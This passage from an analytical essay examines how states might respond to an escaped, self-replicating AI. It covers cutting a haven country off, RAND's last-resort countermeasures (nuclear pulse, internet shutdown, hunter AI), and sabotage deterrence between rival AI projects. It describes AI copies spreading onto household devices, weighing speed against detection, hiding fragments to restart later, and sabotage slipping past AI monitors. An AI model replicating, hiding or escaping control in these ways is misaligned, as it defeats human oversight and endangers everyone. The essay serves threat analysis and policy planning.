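Six months would be far too long against an AI that spread quickly. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days on household devices. If copies doubled every week, six months would allow 26 doublings, more than enough to fill every device within reach. However, a rogue AI might harm its host country, whereas ransomware groups spared Russian victims. A government that felt threatened would need less persuading to act than Russia did.

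### Cutting the haven off

Other states could also leave the AI where it is and try to contain it. Cutting the country's network links would limit the AI's reach, the third condition, without needing the haven's consent. But it would need the cooperation of everyone who carries the country's traffic, including satellite operators. If six neighbours or companies each provide a route, and each has an independent 0.9 chance of closing it, the chance that all six routes close is 0.53. Containing one weak link therefore creates another weakest-link problem among the carriers, unless one or two strong states control every route.

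Cutting a country's international links mostly harms people who have done nothing wrong. The country loses much of its banking, trade and medical supply, and outsiders lose contact with anyone inside who might help. A milder measure is for each state to block suspicious traffic at its own border. Like the islander's dyke around his whole plot, this protects the states that do it, but the AI can send its traffic through a third country.

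States could instead limit the AI's growth by refusing to sell chips to the haven or rent computing power to customers there. A few companies in a few countries make almost all advanced chips, so a small group of governments could do most of this. It would work slowly and would not remove chips already in the country, but it would keep a haven with few chips from getting many. The main drawbacks are lost sales and harm to honest customers. Smuggling would weaken the effect, though it would take many smuggled chips to make a difference.

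### Force

Of the possible responses, a strike on a data centre fits the best-shot rule most closely, because one state with long-range weapons could carry it out and every country would benefit if it worked. That also makes it the response most exposed to the unilateralist's curse that Welchia illustrated. The state might hit the wrong building, or an AI that the host government still controlled. The strike would kill people and might start a war, and striking a nuclear-armed haven could do more harm than the AI would.

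Force also needs a target. It could destroy a known data centre, but copies spread over household devices in a hundred cities offer nothing to bomb. (A global shutdown of the internet or the power supply would avoid the need to find them, and is among RAND's last-resort options in the next section.)

| Response | Condition it attacks | Who must act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | Survival | One donor and a willing haven | Money and staff |
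| Pressure | Survival | A strong state, then the haven | Time, lost trade |
| Cutting network links | Reach | Everybody who provides a route | Isolates a whole population |
| Refusing chips and cloud services | Growth | The few states whose companies supply them | Lost sales, harm to honest users |
| Force | Survival | One strong state | Deaths, risk of war |

If the haven is small, the best use of strong states' effort seems to be denying it chips and helping other countries keep R below 1. This leaves the AI running, but that makes it a poor response only if the AI's survival would itself be a catastrophe.

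### Nuisance or catastrophe

Those who think such an escape would be a catastrophe argue that the other dangers follow once the AI survives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes a replicating system that spreads through the world's infrastructure, hides and improves itself. Copies that are better at evading detection or making money would multiply faster than the rest, until humans reached a "point of no return" and could not regain control.

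Hijacked household devices, however, would for now give a rogue AI only a tiny fraction of the computing power that companies and governments could use against it. The Kimwolf botnet, a record-breaking worldwide network of hijacked devices, mostly television boxes, had about two million machines at its peak. An AI that took over all of them could run about 133,000 copies of itself, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the Anthropic researchers' estimate. Together the copies would produce about 80,000 tokens a second, as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At the speed measured in the experiment, the total would be nearer 52,000 tokens a second. A single large data centre already held about 200,000 H100s in 2025.

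The most capable models would also be hard to move. A specialist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. He was more worried about human attackers using AI. Smaller models are easier to copy but less dangerous. TechRadar explains that sending several gigabytes to each new device leaves a trace defenders can look for, so an AI has to choose between spreading fast and staying hidden.

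The nuisance view is convincing for harms that grow with computing power, such as fraud, spam and floods of traffic. It is less convincing for harms that need only one capable copy and a willing accomplice, such as help in making a biological weapon, because a haven with one good server might be enough for those.

The view also depends on small models staying weak, and they have been improving quickly. Copies might become more effective without any change to their weights. In Anthropic's tests, passing debugging notes from one generation to the next raised the rate of successful installation from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent, 华尔街见闻 reports. Anthropic's researchers also consider forms other than slow growth on household devices possible. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them on two, a powerful model that breaks into data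 centres quickly and one that scams people out of computing credits. An AI of either kind could use a poor haven as a base for reaching richer countries' chips. Whether the haven mattered would then depend on how well those countries guarded their data centres and how quickly they noticed that a customer was an AI.

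## RAND's three last-resort countermeasures

Bombing a data centre stops only the copies of a rogue AI running there. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers how a government could respond to an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He includes only countermeasures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out quickly, without lengthy talks with other countries. He examines three: nuclear explosions high above the ground that damage electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and another AI that attacks the first.

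Vermeer doesn't use the term best-shot, but he chose options that fit it, since a single capable state might carry out any of them on behalf of all. He excludes cutting the power to particular data centres because that is a local measure, and strikes on power stations or computing sites because he thinks they would be hard to extend to the whole world. His conclusions therefore have little bearing on an AI confined to a few buildings.

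There is no agreement on how soon an AI could become this widespread. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. It also reports the view of a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne that the Hugging Face attack showed negligence, not an unusually capable AI. In *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article about his paper, Vermeer says he thinks an AI disaster on the scale of human extinction is improbable, but that governments should prepare for losses of control.

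### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which causes voltage surges in wires and antennas below. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific, Starfish Prime, knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii. A strong enough pulse might destroy the computers that a rogue AI runs on, or the grid that powers them.

The electromagnetic pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. That puts 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, which could ruin small components. A bigger bomb doesn't help much, because the field stops rising at about that level. An explosion below 100 kilometres can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 square kilometres receive more than three quarters of the peak. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100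 detonations. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The atmosphere also needs time to recover between detonations, and nobody knows how long.

Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, so the same antenna would pick up 50 volts instead of 500, and large data centres may well offer similar shielding. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out except by setting off a real pulse. Damage to power grids is more likely, but people depend on the grid too, and an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover before they did.

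Fewer warheads would be enough if the targets were a known list of data centres, but then the authorities could probably cut the power to those buildings instead. The pulse is useful mainly when the AI's copies are too scattered to find, which is also when it takes the most warheads.

The other danger is retaliation. American missiles rising towards a nuclear-armed country would look to its government like the start of a nuclear attack, and Vermeer thinks even partner countries might respond in kind. Eight countries besides the United States have nuclear weapons. If each had an independent 0.95 chance of holding back, the chance that all eight would do so is about 0.66. These chances are illustrative, like the others in this section. One state can fire the warheads, as the best-shot rule requires, but the operation ends well only if every other nuclear power holds back, which is a weakest-link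 condition. Warning them beforehand would improve the odds, but the United States would then no longer be acting alone.

A second state with the same weapons would add very little protection. If shielding defeated the American pulse, it would probably defeat a Chinese or Russian one as well. This is the shared cause of failure that limits the best-shot formula in the first section.

### Shutting down the internet

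An internet shutdown would stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and prevent existing copies from working together. Those copies would keep running, so somebody would still have to remove them and organise the work without the internet.

Vermeer considers the domain name system, the directory that turns domain names into the numerical addresses computers use, the more manageable target. Its top level consists of 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine based in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Those organisations keep nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world. Many networks also store the directory's entries themselves, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers stopped. A rogue AI might not need the directory, because it could store the numerical addresses itself.

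Another method is to have the largest network providers, which form the internet's backbone, withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them. If all of them did so at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But no published list of these providers exists, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. The internet has about 200,000 separately run networks, and an AI that controlled some of them might find its own routes.

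The bluntest method is to disconnect cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks meet. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the ten or twenty largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but those exchange points are in Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and England as well as Virginia. Satellites and private cables would still carry some traffic.

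All three methods fail for the same reason. Engineers built the internet so that traffic can get through if any path stays open, which makes staying connected a best-shot task. Let xᵢ be 1 if path i is open and 0 if it is closed. The network works if max xᵢ is 1, and the shutdown succeeds if

1 − max xᵢ = min(1 − xᵢ)

is 1, which requires every path to be closed. The best-shot rule for anybody trying to communicate is thus the weakest-link rule for anybody trying to stop them. A rogue AI looking for a way through would be in the same position as Conficker's author, who needed only one domain name.

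The shutdown therefore depends on many parties' consent. If each of the 12 root-server organisations had an independent 0.9 chance of agreeing in time, the chance that all 12 did would be 0.28. If American law could reliably compel the nine in the United States, only the three foreign ones would be in doubt, and the chance would rise to 0.73. A government's power over companies in its territory reduces the number of links that can fail, but it doesn't extend to companies abroad. Each additional country that hosts a backbone provider adds a government that may agree too late.

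The result is different if slowing the AI is enough. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for responding to a rogue AI, Gruetzemacher (2026) replies to Vermeer that disruption doesn't require a complete shutdown, though he expects the AI would probably keep spreading. In that case, each provider that disconnects helps in proportion to the traffic it carries, which is close to the summation rule, so each additional willing state helps to some extent.

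The United States could also tell its own backbone providers to cut the country off from the rest of the world. This resembles the islander who builds a dyke around his own plot, but it would come too late, because the scenario assumes that the AI is already both inside and outside the country.

### An AI to hunt the AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI countermeasure. Digital vermin, an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would be programs that copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A hunter/killer AI would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown but calls them highly speculative.

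A hunter has to be able to break into the machines where the rogue AI is running, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that waits for permission may be too slow against an AI that doesn't, while one as independent as its target could become a second rogue AI. Digital vermin raise a similar problem. A built-in off switch would let people remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

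The hunter would have a clear advantage in computing power. A government could give it entire data centres, while a rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into, such as the household devices in the previous section. However, the AI in Vermeer's scenario is already built into important systems, so it might control data centres of its own. Vox reports that the AI researcher Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, broadly agreed with the paper but was even more doubtful about using AI to keep AI in check.

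Would more states with hunters help? Suppose that each hunter has a 0.2 chance of removing the rogue AI and a 0.05 chance of escaping control, and otherwise does nothing. If n states each release one independently, the chance that at least one succeeds and none escapes is

0.95ⁿ − 0.75ⁿ

The chance is 0.20 with one state, rises to 0.56 with seven and falls to 0.36 with twenty. Each hunter is a shot at the rogue AI and also a link that can fail, so the chance rises and falls much as it does in the first section's formula for a defence that needs both. Hunters might also attack one another, since each would be looking for unfamiliar software that spreads by itself.

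States would do better to develop many hunters and release one. If ten states each designed a hunter and tests could show which of them worked, the chance that at least one worked would be 0.89, compared with 0.54 if all ten released theirs without testing. But the tests would need an opponent much like the real one.

Separate designs are valuable because repeating one method may achieve little. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic used AI monitors to look for sabotage in 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitors caught eight attacks every time, so their average detection rate was at least 20 per cent. If every attack had had an independent 20 per cent chance of being caught in each trial, about four would have escaped all ten, but 20 did. These monitors were watching a developer's own models, which is easier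 in some ways than hunting an escaped one, but the result suggests that ten copies of the same hunter would tend to miss the same things.

### Inventing a countermeasure and applying it

As with a software patch, inventing a countermeasure can follow the best-shot rule while applying it follows the weakest-link rule. A hunter that enters machines without permission, as Welchia did, avoids the weakest-link rule, so in principle one state could use it everywhere. That state would have to break into computers in nearly every country, and some of those governments would probably resist.

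*Hephaestus*, a 2026 paper on defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, suggests using many defensive agents with limited powers instead of a single powerful hunter. The agents would work across networks and share what they learn. They would be easier to control than one independent hunter, but the owners of each network would presumably have to let them in, so the best-shot advantage would apply only to designing the agents.

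An adaptive AI also makes countermeasures harder to invent. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested an AI-driven worm on a network of machines and found that it could devise a separate attack for each target. Patching one flaw could stop WannaCry but not a worm like this, so defenders would have to keep inventing new patches. A larger number of capable states would help if they shared what they found.

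The order of the countermeasures affects who has to act. Vermeer suggests that a government might release a hunter, then shut down parts of the internet to limit what is left of the AI, and keep the nuclear pulse as a last resort. Gruetzemacher prefers to contain the AI first, by cutting off the computers, networks or power it depends on, and to use hunters afterwards. He argues that a hunter can't cut off those resources quickly enough to stop an AI that is already doing harm. He also warns that restoring the networks before the AI is gone would undo the containment. As an example, he describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on household devices and starts again when news reports show that the restrictions are easing.

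While the networks are running, one state's hunter could reach machines everywhere. Once they are down, someone has to take it to each isolated network, and all the networks have to be clean before they reconnect. If twenty countries each independently had a 0.99 chance of clearing their machines, the chance that all of them would succeed is 0.82. Releasing the hunter before the shutdown is closer to best-shot, but it gives the AI a chance to flee or fight back, so it makes sense only if the hunter spreads faster than its target.

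| Countermeasure | Who must act | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulse | One nuclear-armed state | Shielding, or retaliation by any other nuclear power |
| Root-server shutdown | 12 organisations in four countries | One that keeps answering, or an AI that doesn't need names |
| Backbone shutdown | Nearly all the largest providers | Routes through smaller networks |
| Hunter, networks running | One state | A stronger rogue AI, or loss of control of the hunter |
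| Hunter, networks down | Every isolated network | One network that reconnects with a copy on it |

### Whom to blame

All of these countermeasures depend on the government knowing that it is facing a rogue AI. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise tested how officials might behave without that knowledge. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts.

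In the first half of the two-hour exercise, a cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, but the players didn't know who was responsible. If it was China, they would treat the attack as an act of war and want to move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they might need a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would want to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The players recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

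A rough calculation shows how sure the players would need to be of the culprit. Suppose that a response aimed at the right culprit is worth 1, one aimed at the wrong culprit is worth −1, and a cautious response is worth 0.4 whoever is to blame. If the players have confidence c in the culprit, the targeted response is worth c − (1 − c), which beats the cautious one only if c is above 0.7. If a mistake could start a war and is worth −5, c has to be above 0.9. The players identified some cautious responses, which they called "no-regret" options, such as strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

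A joint response can also follow the weakest-link rule because each government whose help is essential must correctly identify the attacker. If five governments have to cooperate, and each has an independent 0.8 chance of identifying the attacker correctly, the chance that all five do is 0.33. Each additional essential government lowers that chance, since it might blame a rival instead. Sharing evidence would help considerably by giving the governments the same picture, though it might also lead them all to the same mistake. In the Hugging Face case, two companies with no reason to distrust each other took ten days to combine their evidence.

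In the second half, set a week later, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems around the world. The players wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In all four runs they thought international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and they wanted the two governments to have set up a private channel before the crisis. Players in one run noted that the AI might already have compromised the communications they would need to arrange anything.

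The organisers deliberately withheld the attacker's identity, so it isn't surprising that attribution dominated the discussion. The incompatibility of the responses is stronger evidence, because it came from the players' own reasoning. However, everyone played an American official, so the exercise can't show whether China would have cooperated. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven more games on a different scenario, a Chinese influence campaign that exploits distrust of AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games found that players again struggled to identify the attacker in time, and that the United States and its allies lacked ways to coordinate a response.

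### Preparing with partners

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools probably wouldn't work reliably against an AI that had spread worldwide. In that case, he told Vox, "we have only bad options left to us." He therefore puts the most emphasis on preventing the crisis. If one happens anyway, he thinks planning with partners beforehand matters more than acting alone. He had ruled out any response that began with long negotiations because it would be too slow. But if countries had already negotiated, each could use local measures on its own territory, with much less damage than a pulse or a shutdown would cause.

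The first section's figures support Vermeer, at least for small improvements in many states. With twenty states, adding one countermeasure with a 0.2 chance of success raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.36 to 0.49. If planning instead raised each state's chance of holding from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.82 without any countermeasure. The countermeasure would do better only if its chance of success were above about 0.72, and nothing in Vermeer's analysis suggests that it would be.

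Gruetzemacher agrees that no single nation could manage a widely entrenched AI without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. He peer-reviewed the RAND paper, so his agreement is not fully independent evidence. He lists the lack of discussion of international coordination as one of his framework's main limitations.

For accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If the mechanism fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Against a hostile AI he proposes escalating measures, from isolating single systems to shutting down power, with higher officials authorising each step. He also wants countries to secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity in advance, so that leaders would dare to order a shutdown. A state that has a countermeasure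 but would never use it adds nothing to the chance of rescue. Each state can make these preparations alone, and they would still be useful if its neighbours did nothing.

His other proposals need wider adoption. One would make robots stop working unless a human-controlled system regularly renewed their permission. That does little good if some countries build robots without the feature. Gruetzemacher partly concedes this, saying that many such measures may have limited effect unless countries adopt them widely. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on another RAND paper about safeguards, raises the same objection to protecting infrastructure. It welcomes the idea but considers implementation perhaps the biggest problem, because so much equipment would need protection. It adds that human attackers have already defeated some of the recommended safeguards,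 such as physically disconnecting a system from the internet.

Chips that need permission to run are a more concentrated version of the same idea. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed them in 2024, and Axios notes that versions of the technology already exist but would need to be made harder to get round. The countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to ensure that all of them had the mechanism. If they did, whoever issued the permissions could turn off a rogue AI's chips anywhere, which would turn an unreliable weakest-link defence into something much closer to best-shot. But governments might refuse to buy chips that a foreign power could turn off, and chips already in use would be unaffected.

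*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China could also prepare for an AI that escapes control by building on the emergency-management system it has developed since the early 2000s. But separate national plans wouldn't by themselves produce a joint response. Chatham House, a London research institute, suggests giving international organisations procedures they can activate in a crisis without waiting for states to reach consensus. Someone would still have to decide when the crisis had begun, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Two governments with identical plans might therefore start them days or weeks apart.

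## Sabotage of a dangerous AI project by a rival state

RAND's last-resort countermeasures deal with an AI that has already spread around the world. A rival state could act much earlier, while the system is still in training in a handful of large data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's project at that stage, and that expecting sabotage can keep all of them from racing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other would have fired back.

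### What would prompt an attack

Hendrycks and colleagues write about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state builds it and loses control, the AI endangers every country. If the state keeps control, it may gain weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy, such as ones that can find their nuclear submarines or intercept their missiles. Either way, a rival has a reason to stop the project. Fear of a controlled AI makes states more willing to attack, even when the project would never have led to a rogue AI.

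The clearest trigger for sabotage they name is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards would probably end in loss of control. A government afraid of losing the race might accept a 10 per cent or higher risk of that. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

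### From espionage to missiles

A rival state's intelligence agencies would probably start by spying on the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this might take no more than an unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or the iPhone. Insiders or hackers could then secretly tamper with the training data or the model's weights so that the finished AI performed badly. If that failed, the rival could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The next steps would be missile strikes and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI.

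The case for deterrence rests on how hard sabotage is to prevent. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck. A government that understood this would expect to lose its project before completing it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that such a government would hold back even without a treaty, and that one rival that found the risk unacceptable would be enough to make the threat real.

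They think the powers would have to work to keep the stand-off stable. They want the powers to tell each other which steps would provoke which responses, to build large data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, much as the Americans and Soviets limited missile defences in 1972. They hope the powers will eventually develop superintelligence together, slowly and under joint supervision.

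### How sabotage changes the rule

Hendrycks and colleagues don't speak of weakest links or best shots, so the classification is an inference. Restraint among developers follows the weakest-link rule, because one careless project can endanger everybody. Sabotage puts a best-shot defence behind each link. Let each of n states have a chance p of keeping its own developers from a dangerous project, and let every other state have a chance q of stopping the project if it goes ahead. A lapse then does harm only if all n − 1 other states fail to stop it, so the chance of avoiding harm is

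(1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n − 1))^n

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, five states have a chance of 0.81, compared with 0.59 if they rely on restraint alone. Twenty have 0.97, compared with 0.12. (One state has 0.90, so a handful of states is still worse than one.)

Whether another state helps or hurts depends on what it can do. A sixth state raises the chance from 0.81 to 0.85 if it can sabotage projects but has no advanced developers, and lowers it to 0.78 if it has advanced developers but cannot sabotage anybody. Russia may be close to the first kind of state. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to attack American projects because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

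These figures assume that states will recognise a dangerous project, be able to reach it, and stop it permanently without starting a war. Critics dispute all four assumptions.

### Knowing when to act

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear attack, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify attacking it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a recursion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, is about the latest warning sign a rival could choose. The same AI that writes ordinary software may be able to do AI research, and developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Models also improve after training, when people give them better tools.

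MIRI also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, although another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the power grid to find out. A state could also use a first, mild act of sabotage to signal that a rival had gone too far.

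This answers the complaint about vagueness well, but the complaint about detection less well. Deterring an attack on the power grid works because everybody would notice the attack. In July 2026 OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents' work in somebody else's systems, even with full access to its own records. A recursion on thousands of machines would be easier to notice, but a foreign agency would still have to judge what the machines were doing. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Outsiders can monitor those activities more easily, but restricting them would also delay useful AI.

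A state can also attack because of a mistaken belief about the threat it faces. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. In it, James Fearon argues that AGI won't let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because nobody could rehearse such an attack and the defender could use decoys and isolated networks. If he is right, states have less reason to sabotage a rival's project than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that a government that merely fears such a strike might attack anyway.

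### Projects that are hidden or spread out

Wildeford and Delaney worry that developers could train an AI across many sites or at secret ones, leaving a rival no obvious target. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners can't easily bury them. Hiding or fortifying a data centre would take time and money that its owner could spend on racing, and would alert rivals to its intentions.

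That seems right for now, but Hendrycks and colleagues allow that AI development may later need less computing power and less centralisation. A well-hidden project is hidden from every rival at once, which is the shared cause of failure described in the first section, so adding capable states would not help against it.

Leaving AI projects exposed to rivals also has a downside. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want developers to stop short of the strictest cybersecurity so that foreign governments can see what they're doing. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protecting models against well-funded terrorists but not against the most capable states' top-priority operations. But stolen weights are one way a rogue AI could get loose. Rivals that can easily sabotage a project can probably also steal from it, and each state that steals a copy becomes another place from which the AI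 can escape.

### Whether sabotage only delays

MIRI doubts that sabotage can stop a project. Developers who notice tampering can go back to a saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the strategy games that MIRI's analysis draws on, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. MIRI acknowledges that these games are a small sample.

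If attacks only delay a project, its rivals must succeed repeatedly. Suppose that each successful attack sets the project back six months and that its rivals want to hold it back for five years. They need ten successes in a row. A single rival that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would have only a 0.11 chance of this, because the task has become a weakest-link one in which every round must succeed. If three such rivals each tried independently in every round, the chance would be 0.92. Additional capable states therefore help more when attacks merely delay a project than when one success is enough to stop it. The developer would learn from each attack, though, so later rounds would probably be harder.

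Hendrycks and Khoja quote a different objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Suppose that reaching superintelligence first is worth 100 to a state and that the attempt costs 10. Racing is then worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. If a successful saboteur also inflicted damage of 100, for instance through sanctions or attacks on other targets, a success rate of 45 per cent would be enough to deter the state. But MIRI observes that deterrence by punishment is more likely to lead to war than deterrence by making the project fail.

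Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. It could hold off a dangerous race for some years, until the powers had a safer arrangement. Rivals could aim their threats at the riskiest methods, especially recursion, to push a determined state towards less risky ones. This is more modest than claiming that states will not dare to start. The delay may still be enough to defend against rogue AI if safety researchers use the time well.

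### Whether sabotage would start a war

The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that fear of escalation could deter the saboteur instead, and that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Data centres also run much of the economy and parts of the military, so an attack meant only to slow AI research could look like the start of a larger attack. Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither host country has nuclear weapons.

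Hendrycks and Khoja say that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A known series of steps at least gives both sides a chance to stop after a minor one. They reject the RAND commentary's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. This argument may persuade the state making the threat, but it seems less likely to persuade the target, which may sincerely believe that its project is safe.

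Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then use attacks to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These figures are one person's judgement, but deterrence does need several things to go right, and a state strong enough to strike may still fail to stop the project.

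### Proposals of 2026

RAND researchers have looked for ways to make an attack less attractive. Mueller groups these into protecting the project, threatening retaliation, and offering a rival benefits such as shared technology. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.

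*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals develop, rather than try to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. This strategy is hard to combine with MAIM, which depends on every project remaining vulnerable. It resembles the islander's dyke around his own plot, and has the same weakness if an escaped AI could do harm anywhere. Resilience against a rival's weapons would also do little to stop the rival's developers from being careless.

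In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. The plan needs both governments to slow down, so the weakest-link rule applies between them, and either could ruin the plan by cheating.

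Sabotage could then enforce an agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI proposed in 2023 that countries that had agreed to a moratorium should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. The agreement would define violations in advance, which MAIM does not do. If the two powers slowed down under such an agreement but kept large AI industries, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little on them. If they had dismantled those industries, the same project might take the lead, so its rivals would have much more reason to strike on weak evidence.

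### The unilateralist's curse

A state that can sabotage a dangerous AI project can also sabotage a harmless one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everybody.

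In their model, N agents each consider an action whose true value to the world is V. None of them knows V. Each one sees V plus a random error, and acts if the result is positive. If F(x) is the chance that the error is below x, the chance that at least one agent acts is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the action is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. The mistake happens because the agent with the highest estimate can act alone, and the highest estimate tends to rise with the number of agents. If the action is good, somebody will nearly always take it.

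The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block an action. A joint internet shutdown that needs every government's consent fails if one government underestimates the danger. Misjudgement therefore leads to too many actions under the best-shot rule and too few under the weakest-link rule.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. They can require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting, because an agent who is about to act alone should ask why nobody else has. Or they can accept a group decision even if they disagree with it, for example by following existing law or holding a vote.

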